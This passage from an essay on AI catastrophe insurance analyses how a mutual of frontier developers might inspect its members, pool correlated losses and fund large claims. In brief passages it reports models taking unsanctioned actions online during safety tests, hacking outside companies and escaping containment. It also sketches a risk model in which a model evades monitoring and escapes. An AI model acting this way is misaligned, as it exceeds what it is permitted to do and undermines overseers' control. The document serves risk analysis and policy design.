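Even so, peer pressure sometimes worked slowly. INPO privately criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result. Federal regulators then shut the plant down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. After that, INPO pressed the owner's board for changes, and the company's top executives left. Emergency shutdowns across the industry became much rarer after 1980, but regulators were tightening their own rules at the time, so the effect of peer review is as hard to isolate here as in shipping.

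The comparison with AI also needs care because NEIL covers damage to its members' own plants and their lost output, not harm to outsiders. A different organisation, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), covers that harm, and it belongs to investor-owned insurers. Trout reports that ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases premiums partly on what they find. Strict inspection evidently does not require mutual ownership.

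### Trout's net regulatory effect

Because of moral hazard, inspections alone do not prove that insurance reduces harm. Trout calls the overall result the "net regulatory effect", roughly the harm the insurer's controls prevent minus the harm moral hazard adds.

Suppose an uninsured developer would cause an average of $100 million of harm a year. Once insured, it takes less care, which adds $20 million, but the insurer's inspections and conditions prevent $35 million. Harm falls to $85 million, a net regulatory effect of $15 million. If the inspections and conditions prevented only $10 million, harm would rise to $110 million and the public would be better off without the insurance.

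The research that Trout reviews is mixed. Insurance seems to have reduced severe pollution, such as leaks from waste storage tanks, but sometimes increased small, frequent pollution. In one American study, drivers who accepted monitoring by their insurer were already safer than average, and became 30 percent safer still.

Trout expects mutuals to be particularly good at improving safety, because nearly all the best-known cases of insurers doing so involve mutuals. Members own the insurer, so they keep the savings from preventing accidents, and they know the business well enough to notice when another member is neglecting safety. A mutual for frontier developers would also supervise only a few, very large policies. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones.

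But Trout also warns that a single insurer for the whole industry could hold safety back. Courts tend to judge negligence by comparing a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry. If every developer takes the same weak precautions, none looks negligent, and their insurer pays less. The insurer might then have little interest in safety research that would raise the standard for everyone. Trout's remedy is strict liability, which makes developers liable for harm they cause even if they followed normal practice.

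### Friedman's case for peer monitoring

Friedman argues that a developer that moves staff and computing power from building more capable models to safety may fall behind its rivals, so each has a reason to skimp on safety even if all would prefer to slow down. If developers had to pay for one another's catastrophes, a rival's recklessness would put their own money at risk.

Developers would also have more reason to share safety tools. A method for detecting dangerous behaviour in a model is easy to copy, so its inventor may earn little from it. Under Friedman's rule, the inventor would gain whenever a competitor used the method, because the competitor would be less likely to cause a disaster that the inventor had to help pay for. Developers might sign agreements to share such tools, follow common safety practices and accept outside audits.

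Friedman sees some use even in moral hazard. If developers suspect that a rival has become careless because others will share its losses, they have more reason to put pressure on it.

The rule does not provide a right to inspect anyone. A developer might be very worried about a rival's next model and still have no way to find out how the rival tests it. The clubs solved this by writing access into the contract. A mutual of AI developers would have to do the same, and would also need to know what to look for in an inspection.

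### What happened in cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers have largely failed to improve the security of computer systems, despite trying for more than two decades. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers lacked data, and attackers kept changing their methods. An unexpected wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums.

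Insurers also had trouble telling careful companies from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which often missed how a company had set up its safeguards, and based most premiums on revenue or industry. A company that spent more on security might therefore save nothing on insurance. Insurers that inspected companies more thoroughly risked losing customers to competitors.

The most worrying finding for an AI mutual is that, after an incident, the lawyers whom insurers supply sometimes do not want investigators to record which safeguards were in place, because victims could use the record in court (Schwarcz and Wolff). The insurer reduces its customer's liability but loses the information it needs to prevent the next attack.

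Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* takes a more favourable view, crediting nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which security measures work best.

A mutual with only a few members could send engineers to inspect them instead of relying on questionnaires, and if membership were compulsory, no developer could leave for a less strict insurer. But the mutual would still have few past accidents to learn from, and there would still be little agreement about which safeguards work. There is also no test as simple as a surveyor's check for a leaking hatch that would show whether a model will behave safely in situations nobody has tried.

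### Rivals on the same board

Inspectors would need to see how a developer trains and tests its models, which is the information its competitors would most like to have. INPO had an easier task because the utilities that founded it were mostly regional monopolies and lost little by sharing what they knew. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to the mutual, but those engineers would eventually return to their employers with knowledge of a rival's methods.

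The clubs' method seems safer. Permanent staff or outside inspectors report to the managers, and the board sees only the conclusions. AI Frontiers argues that the vehicle ratings of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, stay honest because insurers have money at stake. This supports outside insurers better than it supports a mutual, because carmakers do not own the insurers that pay for the crash tests, whereas AI developers would own the mutual that employs their inspectors.

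Confidentiality could also make members more willing to report incidents. INPO keeps its plant reports private, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the nuclear regulator to withhold INPO reports that it had received in confidence. But this secrecy also prevents people who live near a badly run plant from reading its reviews. Victims of an AI accident might similarly find it harder to prove what a developer knew. A mutual could keep near misses confidential but disclose the facts of any accident that harmed outsiders.

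Competition law is a more manageable obstacle. Friedman thinks that genuine safety agreements would probably survive American antitrust law, but favors adding an explicit exemption to remove doubt. The exemption's scope would matter a great deal, because sharing test results is quite different from agreeing to limit the development of more powerful models. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies agree to such a limit in November 2026, as Rosario (2026) reports in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*. The limit might be good for safety, but it would also protect the companies that are already ahead.

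Having so few members would give each developer a much stronger reason to care about the others' conduct, but it would also make punishing a member harder. A shipowner who accounts for 0.1 percent of the Group's contributions pays about $90,000 when one claim uses up the whole $90 million that the clubs share. In a mutual of five equal developers, each would pay $18 million towards the same sum. A club loses little when one owner leaves, but a mutual of five that expelled a developer would lose a fifth of its contributions. Members might also go easy on one another to avoid being punished themselves later, or vote for harsh conditions to slow a competitor down.

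An expelled developer could also keep operating, because it does not need to show an insurance certificate before customers use its model. Large customers, cloud providers and lenders could demand proof of cover, as banks do for ships, but a developer with plenty of money and eager customers might not need to deal with anyone who demanded it.

Compulsory membership would fix this by making cover a condition of doing business. It would also let a board of competitors close a company down by withdrawing its cover. A government would probably want to hear an appeal before that happened, and would then need its own inspectors to judge whether the mutual was right.

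## Could a mutual of AI developers pay for a catastrophe?

Even a mutual that inspects its members well will sometimes have to pay for a disaster. Five or six frontier developers could probably cover a loss of a few billion dollars, about the size of the *Dali* claim. They would struggle to cover a loss of $100 billion, and how badly depends partly on how it came about.

One developer's model might fail at thousands of businesses at once, leaving the mutual with a single enormous claim. Several developers might instead suffer losses at the same time because their models share a flaw or one attacker strikes them all. Some disasters would be so large that nobody could compensate the victims.

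### Why pooling needs independent losses

Pooling works because accidents at different companies usually happen at different times. Suppose a mutual has *n* members of equal size. Let σ be the standard deviation of each member's yearly loss, which measures how far the loss typically strays from its average, and let ρ be the correlation between any two members' losses. The standard deviation of the average loss per member is then:

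σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

If the losses are independent, ρ is zero and the formula reduces to σ/√n, which keeps falling as members join. If ρ is above zero, the result never falls below σ√ρ, however many members join.

| Members | Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation of the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.03σ |
| 6 | 0 | 0.41σ |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.76σ |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.71σ |

A thousand members with independent losses can budget for their shares almost exactly. Pooling among six developers with independent losses would still remove more than half of the variation in what each pays. If their losses had a correlation of 0.5, about three-quarters of that variation would remain, and recruiting another 994 members would barely reduce it.

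These correlations are illustrative, since nobody has measured the actual correlation. It is probably above zero, because developers build their models in similar ways. CSIS reports that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs during safety tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside company during a similar test. Similar flaws don't necessarily cause losses in the same year, though, so the correlation for everyday claims could still be low.

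### One faulty model, thousands of customers

Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. An insurer that covers the businesses using a model may think it has thousands of separate risks when it has one. For a developers' mutual, the same event would be a large claim from a single member. If 10,000 businesses each lost $1 million, the claim could reach $10 billion, or $2 billion per member if five members split it equally.

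Contracts would shield the mutual from much of that bill. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS finds comparable terms at other developers. If each of the 10,000 businesses had paid $50,000, they could recover at most $500 million in total and would bear the other $9.5 billion. Copyright claims are an exception because developers promise to protect their customers against them.

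These limits do not bind people who never signed the contract, such as a patient misdiagnosed by a hospital's AI system or a company hacked by a model. The claims most dangerous to the mutual would therefore probably come from third parties. A mutual could also look financially strong after a widespread product failure simply because its members' customers had absorbed most of the loss.

### How the clubs limit correlated losses

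The shipping clubs have thousands of members, but some events could still affect many ships at once. The International Group of P&I Clubs (2021) reported that when it renewed its reinsurance for 2022, reinsurers were worried that malicious cyber attacks, Covid-19 and future pandemics were systemic risks. They agreed to keep covering such claims, but above a certain level they capped the total they would pay for the year.

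For 2026/27, that level is $750 million per claim. Above it, reinsurers will pay up to $1.6 billion a year for malicious cyber claims and a separate $1.6 billion for pandemic claims, according to West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2026/27*. That is enough for one claim that uses up both upper layers. If malware caused three ships to do $1.5 billion of damage each in the same year, the part above $750 million would total $2.25 billion. Reinsurers would pay $1.6 billion of it, and the twelve clubs would share the remaining $650 million.

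The shipowners' cover stays the same, but more of the correlated risk falls on the clubs. The clubs can accept this because they have large free reserves. A new mutual of AI developers would have no such reserves, and one of the main risks its members would want covered is a cyber attack that uses or targets their models.

Reinsurers are stricter about war. They exclude the Group's excess war claims in the waters around Russia and Ukraine, so the Group buys a limited replacement for risks involving Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Gard puts the limit at $125 million, up from $100 million the year before, and one serious casualty could use all of it.

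### What happened to war cover in the Strait of Hormuz

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, reinsurers gave the clubs 72 hours' notice that they would stop covering war risks in the Gulf. Gard's *Notice of cancellation for war risks* (2026) withdrew cover mainly from charterers, traders and offshore units, and left the excess war cover of its mutual members in place. CSIS writes that the clubs' war cover for the Strait of Hormuz was removed on 5 March 2026, making the voyage too risky for shipowners, but the clubs' notices describe a narrower withdrawal.

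The clubs sell charterers' insurance at a fixed price and do not share its claims through the pool. Each club has to find its own reinsurers for this insurance, as Lloyd's List's *No, P&I clubs have not 'cancelled war risk cover'* explains. Shipowners buy their main war insurance elsewhere and could still get it, although new contracts cost four or five times as much as a week earlier. Threats to attack ships did a lot to empty the strait, regardless of what insurers charged.

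The clubs soon restored most of the charterers' cover they had withdrawn, at an extra price. The UK Club had a replacement ready when its cancellation took effect on 3 March (UK P&I Club, *Middle East conflict*, 2026). The American Club took until 10 March, according to its chief executive (Ioannou, *Limited Reinstatement of War Risks Cover*, 2026). Two days later, Britannia offered up to $500 million per ship and voyage, excluding calls at Iranian ports (Britannia P&I, *Persian Gulf & Arabian Gulf War Risks Buy Back Facility*, 2026). A broker quoted by Lloyd's List expected rates that work out at $80,000 to $100,000 for $200 million of cover.

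On 12 March the reinsurers partly withdrew again. They gave the UK Club 24 hours' notice that they were withdrawing cover for voyages through the strait, according to the club's chief underwriting officer in *Extension of Cover for War Liabilities in the Persian/Arabian Gulf* (Beveridge, 2026). After that, charterers who had bought the replacement cover had to get the club's approval and agree a price before each transit.

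A mutual of AI developers could face the same problem. If hackers found a way to take control of several companies' models, reinsurers with a 72-hour cancellation clause could withdraw before most of the damage occurred. The mutual would need reinsurance that reinsurers could not cancel during the year, which would cost more, or enough money of its own to manage without it.

### Could developers pay a large call?

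Once its reserves and reinsurance run out, a mutual has to call on its members for more money. If five equal members shared a $100 billion loss, each would owe $20 billion. If the disaster bankrupted the developer responsible, the other four would owe $25 billion each.

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to a November filing reported by *Fortune*. The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion that quarter, *The Next Web* reported. Neither company could pay $20 billion out of its earnings. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement suggests that a call of $1 billion or $2 billion is realistic.

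Both companies have raised very large sums from investors and might hope to do so again just after an AI disaster. But AI shares would probably have fallen, and governments might be considering whether to suspend the most capable models. Google and Meta could pay more easily because they have profitable advertising businesses. The mutual might therefore depend heavily on them, although they would have the least reason to join voluntarily.

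### What nuclear operators agreed to pay

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes calls on nuclear operators more manageable by fixing them in advance. Each large nuclear site in the United States carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators pay an assessment of up to about $158 million per reactor, in instalments of at most about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors, this can raise about $15 billion.

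The government originally promised to pay the layer above the private insurance, but assessments on the operators later replaced that promise. The government now supports the industry mainly by capping its liability at the total of the two layers. If the damage exceeds that cap, Congress has undertaken to consider further compensation, but victims cannot know in advance how much they would get.

Five developers would each have to pay $3 billion to raise the same $15 billion, or $500 million a year over six years. A company with Anthropic's revenue could probably afford that. Having members pay over several years seems the most practical way for a mutual to cover an accident costing between, say, $5 billion and $15 billion.

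Instalments help only if the members keep earning. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors for a time, so the other operators lost income while being asked to help compensate the victims. The Japanese government advanced the money and arranged to recover much of it over many years. A mutual of AI developers would probably need a similar public loan if governments suspended all its members' models after a disaster.

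Another difference, according to CSIS, is that reactors are in known locations and a serious accident at one is hard to miss. A defective model might cause thousands of small losses in different industries, and lawyers could argue for years over whether they were one event and which company had caused it. The assessment rules would have to define an event precisely, or members would dispute the call.

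Trout wants liability capped, partly because unlimited liability would make premiums prohibitive. Trout expects a cap far above $200 billion to make developers cut back their activity rather than take more care, because higher liability would probably do little to increase spending on safety against such rare disasters. But even $200 billion is more than ten times what the nuclear operators' assessments would raise.

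### Terrorism insurance and government reinsurance

After the attacks of September 2001, American insurers stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer the cover and the government to share their losses after a large attack.

Under the current rules, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its relevant premiums from the previous year. The government pays 80 percent of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $2 billion of claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $1.8 billion, or $560 million in all. The government would pay $1.44 billion. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) explains that if the industry's total losses stay below certain thresholds, the Treasury must recover much or all of its money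 through surcharges on later policies. The programme does not cover losses above $100 billion a year.

CSIS proposes similar federal reinsurance for AI catastrophes, covering losses above an amount that the industry would bear itself. There is a good argument for arranging it early. Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew coverage, as they did for terrorism after 2001.

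Free government reinsurance would reward developers for taking risks at taxpayers' expense, because developers decide how carefully to test their own models. This is less of a problem with terrorism insurance, since the owner of an office tower can do little about terrorism. Britain's terrorism reinsurer, Pool Re, is a mutual of insurers that pays the government for its guarantee. Developers could also pay for government reinsurance, ideally at a higher price when their safety practices are poor.

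### Catastrophe bonds

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil suggest raising money from investors instead, through catastrophe bonds like those insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a special company, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, the company uses the money for compensation and the investors lose some or all of it. Because the money is set aside before the disaster, nobody has to collect it from a struggling developer afterwards.

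Reti and Weil guess that the expected loss would be 2 percent of the investors' money each year. They add four to six times that amount to compensate investors for taking a new and poorly understood risk:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million, or at most half a percent of the cost of a $100 billion disaster. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, helped by rules requiring developers to take part. Even then, it would be one of several layers of coverage.

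The bond also needs a clear trigger. A court award of damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of computing power, would release the money quickly, but might do so after an incident that did little harm. The bond could also pay out when AI losses across the whole industry passed a set total. That would avoid arguments about blame but weaken each developer's incentive to be careful. An industry-wide trigger would suit a mutual fairly well, because its members have already agreed to share losses and the mutual could still charge riskier members more.

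Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane rarely moves the stock market. An AI catastrophe probably would, so investors who also owned technology shares could lose money on both. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could hedge by betting against those shares. They also argue that if the bonds failed to sell, it would be a sign that the risk is higher than developers admit. It might equally mean that investors did not trust the trigger.

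### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

The 2 percent in that calculation is a guess because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Even smaller losses vary so much that their average would be of little use to an insurer. CSIS lists cases of AI producing false content that range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to a $110 million defamation claim against Google.

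Trout replies that insurers can price rare disasters by modelling their causes. Nuclear insurers had too few meltdowns to learn from, so they studied how equipment and safeguards might fail. An AI insurer might estimate that a model attempts something very dangerous once in ten years, that monitoring misses one attempt in 20, and that containment fails in one of every 50 attempts that monitoring misses. Multiplying these figures gives an average of one catastrophe every 10,000 years. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the average cost is $10 million a year.

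That result assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If any model able to evade the monitoring could also escape containment, the chance rises to one in 200 years and the average cost to $500 million. Testing how a more capable model will behave is much harder than testing how often a pump or valve fails. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face first escaped through an unknown flaw in the system meant to contain them. A mutual can still use causal models to find out which safeguards matter most, even if the premium calculated from them could be wrong by a factor of fifty.

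*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper difficulty, which is that analysts may never have thought of the disaster that eventually happens. It recommends inventing scenarios systematically and estimating the cost of each. The American terrorism programme already does something like this. Each year the Treasury describes an attack, and insurers estimate what they would have to pay. The 2026 scenario combines a plane crash on data centres in Virginia with a cyber attack on a cloud provider. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit put the programme's cost at $4 million to $7 million a year and want an equivalent for AI. Such an exercise is good for estimating a scenario's damage, but not its likelihood.

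In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, however, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that concerns about insurability will turn out to be "exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already cover some AI liability without mentioning it, and they expect specialised policies to grow as cyber insurance did in the United States, from very little to $16.6 billion a year.

They are probably right about many ordinary claims, such as injuries and property damage, which insurers can study separately. The growth of cyber insurance is weaker evidence about catastrophes. A $100 billion disaster would cost about six times as much as the whole cyber insurance market, and insurers can run a large business in small claims while excluding the largest ones.

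### Why nobody can insure against extinction

Compensation stops making sense when the catastrophe is human extinction. Levine (2025) points out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that if AI wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to sue. An insurer that promised to pay for extinction would never receive a claim, so the promise would cost it nothing and give it no financial reason to inspect developers. A larger fund or a government guarantee would not change this.

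Only measures that take effect before a catastrophe could reduce the danger. A government could require safety tests before a company trains or releases a model, or charge developers in advance for the risk they create. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends wider use of punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. If a model escaped its developer's control and did $10 million of damage before someone stopped it, a court could order the developer to pay far more than that because the same failure might have killed everyone.

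A mutual that had to share those punitive damages would have a reason to look for such failures early. But if it paid the damages in full, the developer would have much less reason to prevent the failures, so the law might have to forbid the mutual from covering punitive damages.
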